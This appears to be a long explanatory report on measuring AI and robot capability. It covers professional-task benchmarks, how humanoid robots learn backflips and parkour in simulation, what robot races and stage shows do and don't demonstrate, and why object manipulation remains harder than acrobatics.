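An examiner marks a model's exam answers, but at work someone has to pay for its output to be checked. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much this checking reduces the time a model saves. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do one of the study's tasks, and GPT-5 took about four and a half, which makes the model 90 times faster. But an expert took 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, so an expert who redoes the task whenever the work isn't good enough would do so 61% of the time, adding about 246 minutes on average. The total is 360 minutes, 11% less than the expert would take without the model.

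At a win rate of 83%, with everything else unchanged, the total would fall to about 182 minutes, less than half the original time, and most of it would be spent on review. The calculation understates the time saved, because an expert could often fix a flawed draft instead of starting again, but it also leaves out the harm from a disastrous mistake that the reviewer misses. Benjamin Liu, a Stanford doctoral student who collaborated on *Agents' Last Exam*, worries more about missed mistakes than about the pass rates. Agents often produce answers that look plausible but are subtly wrong, and in science, he told The Daily Californian, "a confident wrong answer is more dangerous than no answer".

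### Whether the exam passes were an early sign

In 2023, models could pass professional exams but couldn't do the work, a gap that has narrowed every year since. OpenAI's best score on GDPval rose from 12.5% with GPT-4o to 83.0% with GPT-5.4, which was released less than two years later. The best score on the Berkeley tasks rose by more than half within months.

*Crashing Waves vs Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest evidence. It uses more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the American government's database of occupations and over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% in 2025. They improved across many kinds of work rather than in sudden jumps on a few.

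The standard for success there was modest. Workers rated each output from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning usable without edits, according to Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026). The chance of a 9, meaning superior work, never exceeded 50% for tasks of any length. The researchers chose tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so the 70% doesn't describe whole jobs.

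One reason to expect work scores to lag behind exam scores and then rise quickly is that errors compound over long tasks. If a model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, its exam score rises by only four points, but its chance of finishing a 20-step job rises from 36% to 82%. Something like this may have happened on Barton's accounting tasks, where small requirements compounded and the best models went from below 37% to 100% in about 18 months.

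On this evidence, passing an exam was an early but imprecise sign that a model would be able to do professional work. GPT-4 passed the American accounting exams in 2023, and a model first beat the CPAs' average on Barton's four tasks in 2025. Freelance design had no exam, and a pass in law or finance would have been little help in predicting when an agent could produce a floor plan that a client would accept.

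Exam scores also don't help much in choosing between strong models. GPT-4o trailed the newer models on both the CFA papers and GDPval, so the exams did distinguish older models from newer ones. But GPT-5 beat Claude Opus 4.1 on the first two CFA levels and lost to it on GDPval. And o4-mini, which came first among 23 models on Shetty and colleagues' CFA Level III papers, had a win rate of only 29.1% against professionals.

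## How a humanoid robot learns a backflip

Language models learned their exam material from existing text, but nobody had a comparable record of what each motor in a humanoid robot should do during a backflip. Boston Dynamics' engineers calculated the movements of the hydraulic Atlas, which did a backflip in 2017. IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Shows Off Parkour Skills* describes the film of that backflip as so unlikely-looking that it first seemed to be computer graphics. The newest Atlas and most other humanoids that do flips instead learn by trial and error in simulation.

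A robot has to get most of a backflip right before it leaves the ground, because in the air it has nothing to push against and can't gain angular momentum. If its push-off raises its centre of mass by 30 cm, it has about half a second in the air to complete most of a full turn, so it must spin at nearly two turns a second. It can still change how fast it turns by changing shape. If tucking in its arms and legs cuts its moment of inertia (its resistance to turning) by a third, it turns 1.5 times as fast.

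### Calculating the movement

Boston Dynamics' engineers described each stunt in broad terms, and an optimisation program turned the description into a reference movement, a schedule of how the whole body should move. The program searched for a schedule that obeyed the laws of motion and stayed within the strength of the joints. It did not need to be fast, because it ran long before the robot moved.

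A foot that slips slightly at take-off changes the whole flight, and replaying a fixed reference can't correct for that. Atlas therefore also used model-predictive control, which recalculates the forces while the robot moves. The controller reads the sensors and uses a mathematical model of the robot to predict where different forces would take it over the next short period. It picks the forces whose predicted result stays closest to the reference, applies them briefly, then reads the sensors again and repeats. After a slip, the next prediction starts from the slipped position, so the controller can push harder with the other leg or change the timing of the jump.

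According to Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum*, the method's model must be detailed enough to predict the robot's motion but simple enough to compute in time, and wrong predictions usually make Atlas fall over. During the early dance and parkour routines, the controller treated the robot as little more than a single mass with a certain resistance to turning. A later version included the momentum of every limb, which let it make Atlas tuck during a flip to spin faster and spread its limbs to slow down for the landing.

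Much of the 2021 parkour routine depended on preparation. According to Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas*, engineers gave the robot a rough map that listed the obstacles and the stunt to do at each. A depth camera, which measures distances, supplied the exact positions 15 times a second. If someone moved a box half a metre to the side, Atlas found it and jumped there, but it stopped if the box was too far away. The controller could adapt a jump off a 40 cm platform to a 52 cm one, but it couldn't go from a fast forward jog into a backflip. Benjamin Stephens, who led the work on Atlas's controls, called the result "kind of a choreographed routine", according to Futurism.

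In its video description for *Atlas* (2019), Boston Dynamics put the success rate of an earlier gymnastics routine at about 80%. That was impressive for the time, but engineers had to design or animate every movement and needed a model that the robot's computer could solve in mid-air.

### Training a policy to follow a person

With motion tracking, most of the calculation happens before the robot jumps. A computer trains a control policy in simulation to follow a reference movement, and during the flip the policy only has to turn sensor readings into commands. *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in about 10 milliseconds on the onboard computer of the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.3 metres tall.

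The reference motion usually starts as a recording of a person. Software then fits the recording to the robot's body, a step engineers call retargeting. A gymnast has a flexible spine and different proportions, so copying her joint angles could leave the robot's feet above the floor or inside it. The software instead looks for joint angles that put the robot's hands, feet and torso in corresponding places within the range of its 29 joints.

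In training, the policy controls a simulated copy of the robot. Fifty times a second, it receives the angle and speed of every joint, the rotation of the body, its last command and the next target from the reference. It returns a target angle for each joint. Each motor then applies a torque that grows with the joint's distance from its target, minus a damping term that grows with the joint's speed.

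After each step, a program scores how well the simulated robot matches the reference. The score has the form

reward = w₁ exp(−k₁e₁²) + w₂ exp(−k₂e₂²) + …

where each *e* is one kind of error, each *k* sets how fast the term shrinks as that error grows, and each *w* is a weight. For the positions of body parts, Wang and colleagues use a weight of 1 and a *k* of 1/0.3², or about 11.1, with the error in metres. An error of 5 cm gives exp(−11.1 × 0.0025) = 0.97, almost the full point. An error of 60 cm gives exp(−11.1 × 0.36) = 0.02, almost nothing. Other terms score the tilt of each body part, its speed and its rotation, as well as the position and tilt of the torso. A perfect match earns 5 points per step. The program deducts points for jerky commands, for joints pushed past their limits and for unwanted contacts.

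Getting 10 cm closer to the reference raises the position term by 0.19 if the error was 15 cm, but by only 0.04 if it was 60 cm, so a policy that is far off learns little from small improvements. Wang and colleagues therefore end an attempt when the torso, a hand or a foot is more than 25 cm too high or too low, or when the torso tilts too far from the reference. Ending early also discourages falls, because the policy loses the points it could still have earned.

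### Preparing for a robot that differs from the simulation

A policy trained in only one simulation may depend on details that don't hold in the real world, such as a floor with the same grip everywhere. To prevent this, engineers randomly vary the simulation during training, a technique called domain randomisation. Wang and colleagues vary the floor's coefficient of static friction from 0.3 to 1.6, shift the robot's centre of mass by up to 5 cm, delay commands by up to 15 milliseconds and shove the robot every one to three seconds. The policy doesn't receive these values, so it can earn a high average reward only with movements that tolerate all of them.

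A policy trained to cope with too much variation, such as every possible floor, may become so cautious that it never jumps hard enough, a problem that *ASAP* (2025) describes. Its remedy is to collect data from the physical robot, use it to bring the simulation closer to reality, and then continue training. This narrows the range of conditions the policy has to tolerate, but it requires a robot that can already attempt the movement without breaking.

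The last step is sim-to-real transfer, which means running the trained policy on the physical robot. Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, who work on Atlas at Boston Dynamics, describe much the same sequence for the current, electric model. They start from an animation, a demonstration by teleoperation or a more abstract goal, and they vary conditions such as floor friction and motor strength. They write that a policy that looks good in simulation generally looks good on the robot. After each test, they use the robot's data to adjust the training. They aim to train and deploy a new behaviour in as little as a day.

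### From animated characters to machines

The method began in computer animation. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to train simulated characters to imitate example clips. The characters also learned complex recoveries, which a fixed animation cannot provide. *SFV* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) replaced motion capture, which requires a studio and special equipment, with ordinary video.

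Three years later, *AMP*, by Peng, Ma and colleagues, replaced the hand-written tracking reward with a style reward from a second program, which was trained to score how much a character's movement resembled a collection of clips. Researchers could then give the character a goal, such as getting through an obstacle course, without specifying which clip to use where.

All these characters existed only in simulation, where the physics is the same in testing as in training and motors don't overheat. By 2025 researchers had brought motion tracking to physical humanoids. *ASAP* did so on the G1, and *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reported jumping spins, sprints and cartwheels. The basic reward changed little. The two 2026 systems described below both train their experts with the *BeyondMimic* method, which scores tracking errors in the style of *DeepMimic*. Much of the progress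 since 2018 has come from making policies work on hardware and combining many movements.

### OmniXtreme: one policy for many movements

By 2025 engineers could train a policy to do one flip well, but a single policy trained by reinforcement learning on many different movements tended to move cautiously and fail at the hardest ones. Wang and colleagues at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, Unitree and several universities attribute this partly to interference, in which a change that improves one movement can make another worse. Their solution has two training stages.

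In the first stage, researchers train a separate expert policy for each movement and then train a single student policy to imitate all of them. The student controls the simulated robot, and at each step the program looks up what the expert for that movement would have done and adjusts the student towards that action. The student needs to be in control because its mistakes lead to positions that an expert would rarely reach, and it has to learn how to recover from them.

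The student produces its commands by flow matching, a technique that turns random numbers into a useful output in small steps. If the expert's command for one joint is 0.8 and the student starts from a random value of −0.2, a perfectly trained student would predict the difference of 1.0 and cover it in five steps of 0.2. Wang and colleagues found that larger networks improved this kind of policy more than a conventional one.

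The second stage prepares the policy for real motors. Wang and colleagues freeze the student and use reinforcement learning to train a small second policy that adds corrections to the student's commands. The simulation now accounts for motors delivering less torque at high speeds. When a knee motor pushes in the direction it is already moving, its torque limit is 111 newton metres up to a speed of 14.5 radians a second. The limit then falls steadily, to half that torque at 18.6 radians a second and zero at 22.7.

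When the knees brake hard on landing, the motors generate power, which can trigger the robot's electrical protection. The program therefore also deducts points when a knee's braking power, P, exceeds 150 watts. The deduction is 10 × ((P − 150)/500)², which comes to 0.4 points at 250 watts and 10 points at 650 watts, twice the reward for perfect tracking in a step.

In simulation, the complete system followed 95.6% of the extreme movements to the end, compared with 89.2% for a conventional student that imitated experts and 79.5% for a policy trained on everything at once by reinforcement learning. The second stage raised the simulated result only from 95.2% to 95.6%, but without it, the real robot's flips were unstable and its acrobatics consistently failed. Wang and colleagues describe these robot results only with labels such as "stable" or "unstable" and give no trial counts.

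The published results include counts for the finished system, which attempted 24 movements on a G1. The failure counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Movements | Attempts | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 7 | 55 | 2 | 96.4% |
| Handsprings | 5 | 35 | 4 | 88.6% |
| Acrobatics | 4 | 15 | 3 | 80.0% |
| Breakdance | 5 | 22 | 3 | 86.4% |
| Martial arts | 3 | 30 | 2 | 93.3% |
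| All | 24 | 157 | 14 | 91.1% |

This is the basis for the rate of "over 90 percent" in Beijing Daily's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026). It is a good result for one policy, but not the success rate of a backflip. The flips include a forward roll and a backward roll, and a backflip appears in the description of only one of the seven. The list of groups also puts a low crawl among the handsprings, perhaps by mistake. An attempt counted as a success if nobody had to intervene and no safety cut-off stopped the robot, so a sloppy flip could pass. The smaller groups had too few attempts to give precise rates. Acrobatics had 12 successes in 15 attempts, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

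### Perceptive Humanoid Parkour: choosing the movement

OmniXtreme follows whichever movement someone selects. Its policy receives no camera images, so it would start the same flip even in front of a wall. *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, the University of California, Berkeley, and two other universities, describes a policy that uses the robot's depth camera to choose whether to step over an obstacle, climb it, vault it or roll off it. A person still steers by setting a speed and direction.

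Wu and colleagues had over eight minutes of walking and running clips but only about 66 seconds of parkour, including a single vault of 1.5 seconds. A policy that always practised the same run-up would fail whenever it reached the obstacle on the wrong foot. They solved this with motion matching, a technique from video games. A program represents each moment in the clips as 27 numbers, such as the speeds of the feet and the path of the body over the next second. To join a walk to a vault, it searches the last few steps before the vault for the moment whose numbers have the smallest squared difference from the current ones, then switches to that moment and smooths the join. Starting at different distances from the obstacle changes the final steps, so the program can make many run-ups from one clip.

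They then trained experts on these longer movements and had a student imitate them, as in OmniXtreme. The experts received the robot's exact position in the simulated world, which a real robot doesn't have. The student received only depth images of 58 by 87 pixels and readings from the robot's own body.

A student trained only by imitation failed to climb a 76 cm obstacle. It put its hands in the right place but stalled when it had to pull itself up. The pull-up needs a short burst of torque, and an imitation score averaged over every step hardly changes if the burst is slightly too weak. Wu and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for the outcome of the whole attempt. Their comparison of training methods shows how much each part contributed. The figures are for a 76 cm obstacle at a walking speed of one metre a second, in simulation.

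| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human movements | 0% |
| Human clips without the joined run-ups | 0% |
| Joined clips, but no experts to imitate | 8% |
| Experts and imitation only | 3% |
| Experts, imitation and reinforcement learning | 95% |

Human recordings matter partly because they give the training program solutions that trial and error may never find. The robot in the first row learned to step onto a 36 cm obstacle without recordings, but it never discovered that it could climb a higher one with its arms, even though it received an exact map of the terrain. In *Humanoid Parkour Learning*, Zhuang and Yao had also trained a humanoid without human movements, and it jumped onto a 42 cm platform.

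With this policy, the physical G1 climbed a 1.25-metre wall, 96% of its own height, in less than four seconds. It also crossed a course of several obstacles in one continuous 60-second run. During another run, which lasted 48 seconds, the researchers moved obstacles by about half a metre, and the robot adjusted its approach and finished. These runs are more impressive than a fixed routine because nobody had told the robot which stunt to do where, and because the policy had trained on motion-matching examples with only one obstacle at a time.

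The evidence on reliability is weaker than it is for OmniXtreme. Wu and colleagues ran 500 simulated trials of each task, and the full method succeeded in 90% to 100% of them. But they don't report how many times the physical robot attempted the tasks or fell, and their simulated tests stop at 94 cm.

### Why acrobatics suit simulation

A backflip is easier to simulate than most household tasks, though it looks harder. Engineers know the robot's body because they or the manufacturer built it and can measure its weight, lengths and motors. Boston Dynamics designed the electric Atlas partly to make it easier to simulate. The robot has only two types of motor, its two arms are identical, and so are its two legs. Rodriguez and colleagues credit this simplicity for much of their simulation's accuracy.

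The surroundings are simple to simulate too. A simulated gym floor needs a height, a friction coefficient and perhaps a little bounce, and the obstacles in the parkour training were boxes. The reference motion specifies where the body should be at every moment, so a program can score every attempt automatically.

A simulated robot that lands on its head can start again undamaged, so it can fail many times as it learns. Wu and colleagues ran 16,384 simulated robots in parallel for 20,000 rounds of training and collected 24 steps from each robot per round, or nearly 8 billion steps in total. At 50 steps a second, a single robot would need about five years of continuous running to collect that many, and it would fall often during the first year.

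### Where the method breaks

The simulation has to model whatever determines whether a movement succeeds, but hard landings strain parts of the robot that it models poorly. Wang and colleagues attribute most of OmniXtreme's failures to landings that overloaded the motors, exceeded the power limits or pulled the battery voltage too low. They don't blame poor balance or tracking, because the same movements worked reliably in simulation. They suggest modeling the motors and battery more completely, but say it is still difficult to simulate accurately how torque, speed, current and voltage affect each other.

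It is also unclear how well the policies handle movements they haven't practised. OmniXtreme followed 89.5% of a set of unfamiliar clips in simulation, but these were mostly walking, turning and simple dancing, so the result isn't evidence that it could do a new kind of somersault from a recording alone. A new stunt normally takes a new clip and more training, and clips of extreme movements are scarce. Some stunts may also be impossible for a particular robot, regardless of training.

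Perception can also fail. The parkour system's camera has a short range and a narrow view, so at high speed the robot may have to commit to a move before it has measured the whole obstacle. The policy's depth images contain only distances, so the robot couldn't distinguish a cardboard box from a concrete block of the same size until it put its weight on one. Wu and colleagues add that the G1's hands are too weak for it to hang from an edge. Simulation is also less useful when a robot has to handle loose objects, because engineers often don't know their weight and grip.

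### What Boston Dynamics says acrobatics are for

Boston Dynamics has never presented the backflip as useful work. When it released the parkour film in 2021, it said the ability might never be commercially useful. Scott Kuindersma, then the Atlas team lead, described parkour as a way to create movements at the limits of the robot's abilities and make them work together in one control system. He added that parkour doesn't force engineers to address many other important problems.

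The company's reasons are more practical now that it is preparing Atlas for factories. In February 2026 it released film of the electric Atlas doing a cartwheel and then a back tumble, including some of the falls. Ko (2026) reports in *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot moves more like a gymnast than machine* that the company said it had completed the final validation of the robot's mobility limits. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a 90-kilogram robot can do backflips and handstands only because it gets rid of heat well, which should also let it work in hot places. They also say that acrobatics train skills that transfer to other tasks, such as balancing, moving in tight spaces and recovering from a slip.

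The argument about heat is plausible, although a flip lasts seconds rather than the hours of a factory shift. The claim about transfer is harder to assess, because the company gives no comparison of robots that did and didn't practise acrobatics. In its best example of shared progress, work on handling objects helped with acrobatics, rather than the reverse. Engineers gave the hydraulic Atlas's controller a model of every limb so that the robot could carry and throw heavy objects, and the same model then let it tuck and spread its limbs during a flip. A policy that has learned only to track a backflip doesn't directly help a robot carry a box, though both tasks can use the same motors, simulator and training procedure.

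## What robot races, records and stage shows measure

The public mostly sees humanoid robots in races, at contests, on stage and in company videos. A race result is usually better evidence than a company video, because race officials time every robot that starts, while a company films its own robot and chooses what to release. But races have their own conditions, including rules on steering, battery changes and help after a fall.

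### The Beijing half marathons

Robots have run the half marathon in Beijing's E-Town district twice, in April 2025 and April 2026. Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won the first race. It fell once, used three batteries and ran behind a man who wore a signalling device on his lower back so that it could mimic his movements, according to Fortune (2025). Caixin Global's *Beijing’s Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They’ll Be Back* (2025) mentions three battery changes, which would mean four batteries. Only six of the 21 robots in that race finished, and many kept falling, lost their heads or spun out of control, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026).

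The phone maker Honor built the two fastest robots in the second race. An operator steered one by remote control, and it finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds. The other, called Lightning, steered itself and took 50 minutes 26 seconds. The organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, which turned 48:19 into 57:59 and made Lightning the winner. The human record, held by Jacob Kiplimo, is 57:20, so on adjusted times only Lightning beat it.

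| | 2025 winner | 2026 winner |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Tiangong Ultra | Lightning |
| Time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| Average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |
| Steering | Followed a man with a signalling device | Steered itself |
| Falls | One | One, after hitting a barricade |

Remote control makes the race easier, but the operator only keeps the robot on the road. The control policy keeps it upright, because people react too slowly to do that.

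Lightning also had some help. The rules let people intervene with self-steering robots in four situations (Li, 2026), and the organisers had promised to help teams map the course (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025). When Lightning hit the barricade near the end and fell, people helped it up.

A winning time is also a poor measure of the typical robot. More than 100 teams entered in 2026, about five times as many as the year before, and a bigger field tends to have a faster winner even if the average entrant is no better. The bigger field alone could hardly have tripled the winning speed. Still, the share of robots that finished would be a better measure of reliability. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), a judge accompanied each robot and recorded its battery swaps and penalties, while a chip recorded its time. The organisers must therefore know how many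 robots finished and how many batteries they used, but their announcement gives only the winner's time. They set a limit of 3 hours and 40 minutes, according to Xinhua Silk Road, so they probably expected many robots to be far slower than Lightning.

### The World Humanoid Robot Games

In August 2026, 666 teams brought 2,056 robots to Beijing's speed-skating oval for the second World Humanoid Robot Games. Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026) compares the best results with those from the first Games a year earlier.

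| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26 |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | – |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | – |

The running times are good evidence of the robots' speed. Robots had to complete every track event autonomously except the two obstacle races, according to *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (People's Daily Online, 2026). *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (Global Times, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the 400-metre final used Honor's Lightning and finished in 39.45, 39.66 and 40.08 seconds. Because different teams using the same model finished within 2% of each other, these times are better evidence of reliable speed than a single record.

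Comparisons with people are less straightforward. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) notes that the human high jump record of 2.45 metres came from a jump with a run-up, which is a different event. Scott Walter of the investment fund RoboStrategy told the site that the fastest robots had no wrists or hands, and fewer joints than usual in their shoulders, elbows, hips and ankles. This saves weight where it matters most, because each part of a limb adds resistance to swinging in proportion to the square of its distance from the joint. A kilogram 80 cm from the hip adds four times as much resistance as one 40 cm away.

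Walter said these robots could not stop without crashing, and that the winners were in no condition to stand on the podium afterwards. The robot that ran 9.39 seconds on the opening day lost its balance right after the finish and crashed. Only one team completed the 4 × 100 metre relay, in which the robots had to slow down, avoid each other and pass a baton.

The Games also included 21 events based on jobs in homes, shops and factories. Teams could use teleoperation (remote control by a person), but it had a weighting of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for full autonomy. This penalty is much heavier than the one in the half marathon, which makes sense because a person who guides a robot's hands does the seeing and deciding for it, and these are a large part of the job.

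### Stage shows

A stage show usually isn't timed or scored. *China's New 'Superman' Robot Is A Back-Flipping, Record-Breaking Powerhouse* (Sayers, 2026) briefly mentions the 2026 Spring Festival Gala, China's televised New Year show, where Unitree's G1 and H2 robots performed complex choreography alongside young martial arts students. Such a routine tests whether several robots can repeat a rehearsed sequence on cue without hitting the students. If the show is live, the company can't choose its best take. But the producers settle the floor, the music and everyone's positions in advance, so a clean performance is weak evidence of how the robots would handle a change.

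Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) describes two shows that went wrong. In Shenzhen, a robot dancing to "Billie Jean" stumbled over a step, recovered, and fell in the same spot. It may well have been following its routine without detecting the step. In Shaanxi, a Unitree robot approached the audience while swinging its arms and struck a boy in the face.

### Superman and the H2-X

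Unitree released a video of its "Superman" robot on 17 August 2026, two days before its shares were due to start trading in Shanghai. The figure of 12.66 metres per second comes from that video, which also shows the robot jumping two metres from a standing start, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026).

The speed is a peak, so it should be compared with Bolt's peak rather than with a 100-metre time. ABP Live's *China’s ‘Superman’ Robot Can Jump 2 Metres* (2026) puts Bolt's peak at about 12.42 metres per second. Unitree's figure is believable because Tiangong Ultra averaged 11.6 metres per second, including the start, in its 8.64-second run at the Games. If Tiangong Ultra's top speed was 12.66 metres per second, it would have had to reach that speed in about a second and a half. A humanoid can evidently run about that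 fast, although this doesn't prove that Superman did.

The jump is harder to interpret, because the height depends on what part of the robot Unitree measured. If Superman's feet rose two metres with its legs straight, its whole body rose two metres. If it pulled its feet up by 60 cm, its body rose only 1.4 metres, which takes 30% less energy. The press compared the jump with a human record of 1.7 or 1.8 metres, which must allow for tucked legs, since nobody can lift their whole body that far.

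On 21 October 2026, Unitree unveiled another robot, the H2-X. The company's video shows it kicking in a car door, lifting the front of a vehicle and doing a flip off a platform about four metres high. The next day, at a conference in Hangzhou, an H2-X failed a side flip and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). The robot fell on a padded mat, and its right lower leg came off at the joint, according to World Journal's *更能打？* (2026). Unitree had not commented publicly by 25 October.

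The fall doesn't show that the H2-X usually fails. Even if a robot lands 19 of every 20 side flips, people are much more likely to share footage of the one it misses. An earlier company video shows the smaller G1 landing a side flip, according to Live Science's *Watch this humanoid robot perform a side flip for the first time*, but nobody outside Unitree knows how often either robot succeeds. The damage is more worrying than the fall, because Unitree intends the H2-X for security and emergency rescue, and a robot for that work should be able to survive a fall onto a mat.

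### What a video cannot show

Atlas vaulted the balance beam cleanly about half the time, but a company can film a good take of a stunt that rarely works. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10% of attempts. Its chance of failing 20 times in a row is 12% (0.9^20), so a company that films 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one good take. With 50 attempts, the chance is 99.5%.

Even a long run of successes leaves some uncertainty about a robot's failure rate. A robot that fails 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of completing 30 attempts without a failure. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a run would have a 5% chance of occurring, which is 9.5% for 30 attempts. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer, so it takes about 300 attempts without a failure to bring the bound down to 1%. At that rate, a robot that repeats a movement 1,000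 times a day would fail about ten times a day.

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, so thirty clean flips on a laboratory mat would not give a bound on the failure rate on a stage.

A company or organiser could make a feat much more informative by publishing four facts:

- How many times the robot attempted it, including the attempts that nobody released. A contest reveals more of these than a video, because the heats are public.
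- What a person did during the attempt. "Remote-controlled" can mean choosing a direction or guiding every movement of a hand, and "autonomous" can still allow help after a fall.
- Whether the robot had practised in that place. Wang He, the founder of the robot company Galbot, told Global Times that robots can handle clothes after targeted training but may succeed less often with unfamiliar objects or surroundings. His robots had just won the home event at the Games.
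- Whether engineers built or altered the robot for that one task. Walter suggests the decathlon as a better test, since one robot would have to run, jump and throw.

### What the races do establish

The races are strong evidence of better motors. Han Gang, a motion-control expert at the centre that built Tiangong Ultra, told People's Daily Online that the robot's joints had a torque of 300 newton metres in 2025 and that stronger joints have since become common across the industry. He also credits lighter materials, better control and batteries that discharge faster, and says no single breakthrough explains the results.

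The half marathon also tests how well a robot handles heat, which a sprint barely does. The heat in a motor's windings rises roughly with the square of its torque, so a motor that pushes 1.5 times as hard produces 2.25 times as much heat. Honor gave Lightning a liquid-cooling system, according to PBS (2026), and running for 50 minutes at 25 km/h suggests that it works. The race is weaker evidence about battery life, because the rules allowed battery swaps.

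Balance at speed has clearly improved too. The 2026 half marathon had more than ten types of terrain, including slopes, curves and narrow sections. Walter calls locomotion "mostly solved". That seems too strong, because some of the fastest robots couldn't stop safely.

Engineers have also become very quick at building robots for a known test. Unitree says it developed Superman in just over three months. Li describes a half-marathon entrant that a young Chinese company built from scratch in just over two months, using joint motors from a four-legged robot already in mass production. The entrant has 12 joint motors, while the G1 that did flips in the OmniXtreme tests has 29 joints. The roboticist Alan Fern of Oregon State University thinks the half marathon reflects the strength of Chinese hardware manufacturing more than any significant scientific advance, and the entrant's mass-produced motors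 fit that description well.

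## Why handling objects is harder for robots than acrobatics

At the Beijing Games in August 2026, humanoid robots broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026). Most people would have expected the reverse, because hammering a nail is easy for almost anyone, while 8.64 seconds for 100 metres is faster than any human can run.

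### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. In *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*, Gordon (2025) quotes a shorter version from the investor Stephanie Zhan, "What looks hard is easy, but what looks easy is really hard." The shorter version has held up better because Moravec counted mobility among the hard skills, and robots can now run, climb and vault.

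Moravec's explanation was that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds models for robots, similarly argues that people notice the effort of solving an integral but not of picking up a knife, because their brains evolved to handle objects. This explains why people misjudge what is difficult, but it is less useful for predicting which physical skills robots will learn first. Animals were running long before any of them used tools, so by this reasoning running should be harder to reproduce, yet robots are better at running than at using tools.

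Another explanation is that handling objects involves contact with things the robot doesn't know. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, showed a film of his robot skipping down a sidewalk and pointed out that it interacted only with the ground. A person who picks up a bottle uses vision to correct the movement continuously, and Pathak said the same is true of climbing stairs. The stairs example dated quickly, because a Unitree G1 climbed a wall almost as high as itself in 2026.

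Contact also makes simulation less useful. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, notes that simulation works well for walking and backflips but is notoriously unreliable for manipulation (grasping, moving and using objects). A grasp depends on exactly where the surfaces touch, how they deform, and how microscopic roughness changes the friction. Engineers can hardly measure these things, let alone model them, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. By comparison, in OmniXtreme's training, a robot whose body was 5 cm out of place lost only 3% of the points for position.

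Other roboticists blame robots' lack of a sense of touch or a shortage of training data. Both explanations are about how robots learn to use their hands.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Many robots now learn to handle objects with a vision-language-action model. Developers start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, so it can recognise a teapot and connect it with making tea. They then train it to output movements. The model receives camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and the current positions of the robot's joints. It returns an action chunk, a short sequence of commands that often covers about a second. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and the model produces the next one from new images.

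Most of the training data comes from teleoperation. A person steers the robot while a computer records the images and commands, and the model is then trained to imitate those commands. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the roboticist Benjie Holson describes operators repeating an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. The operators usually can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists or what its fingers touch, and they can do little with the fingers except open and close them. The model therefore can't learn from the recordings how to do tasks that these limits prevent.

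Video of people is far more plentiful than robot data but contains no motor commands. Developers can use it to teach a model how hands and objects move, and rely on robot data for the commands. Reinforcement learning can then improve the model beyond its demonstrations by having the robot practise the task. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced a model trained with reinforcement learning to raise its success rate and speed on real tasks.

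### One system in detail

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is an annual contest for robots in simulated homes. In 2026 it set 100 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and supplied 200 teleoperated demonstrations of each, 1,950 hours in all. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model for all 100 tasks. The model builds on π0.5, a vision-language-action model that Physical Intelligence had released for others to use. The simulated robot has a mobile base instead of legs, a torso that bends, and two arms with two-finger grippers.

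The robot has one camera on its head and one on each wrist. The model shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and converts it to 256 tokens, the same kind of unit a language model uses for text. It also receives 21 numbers that describe the robot's state: three for the base, two for the torso, seven for each arm and one for each gripper.

The contest has a fixed list of tasks, so Larchenko and colleagues replaced the usual text instruction with a code for each task, which the model learns in training. As a result, the model can't take a new instruction, which a general household robot would have to do.

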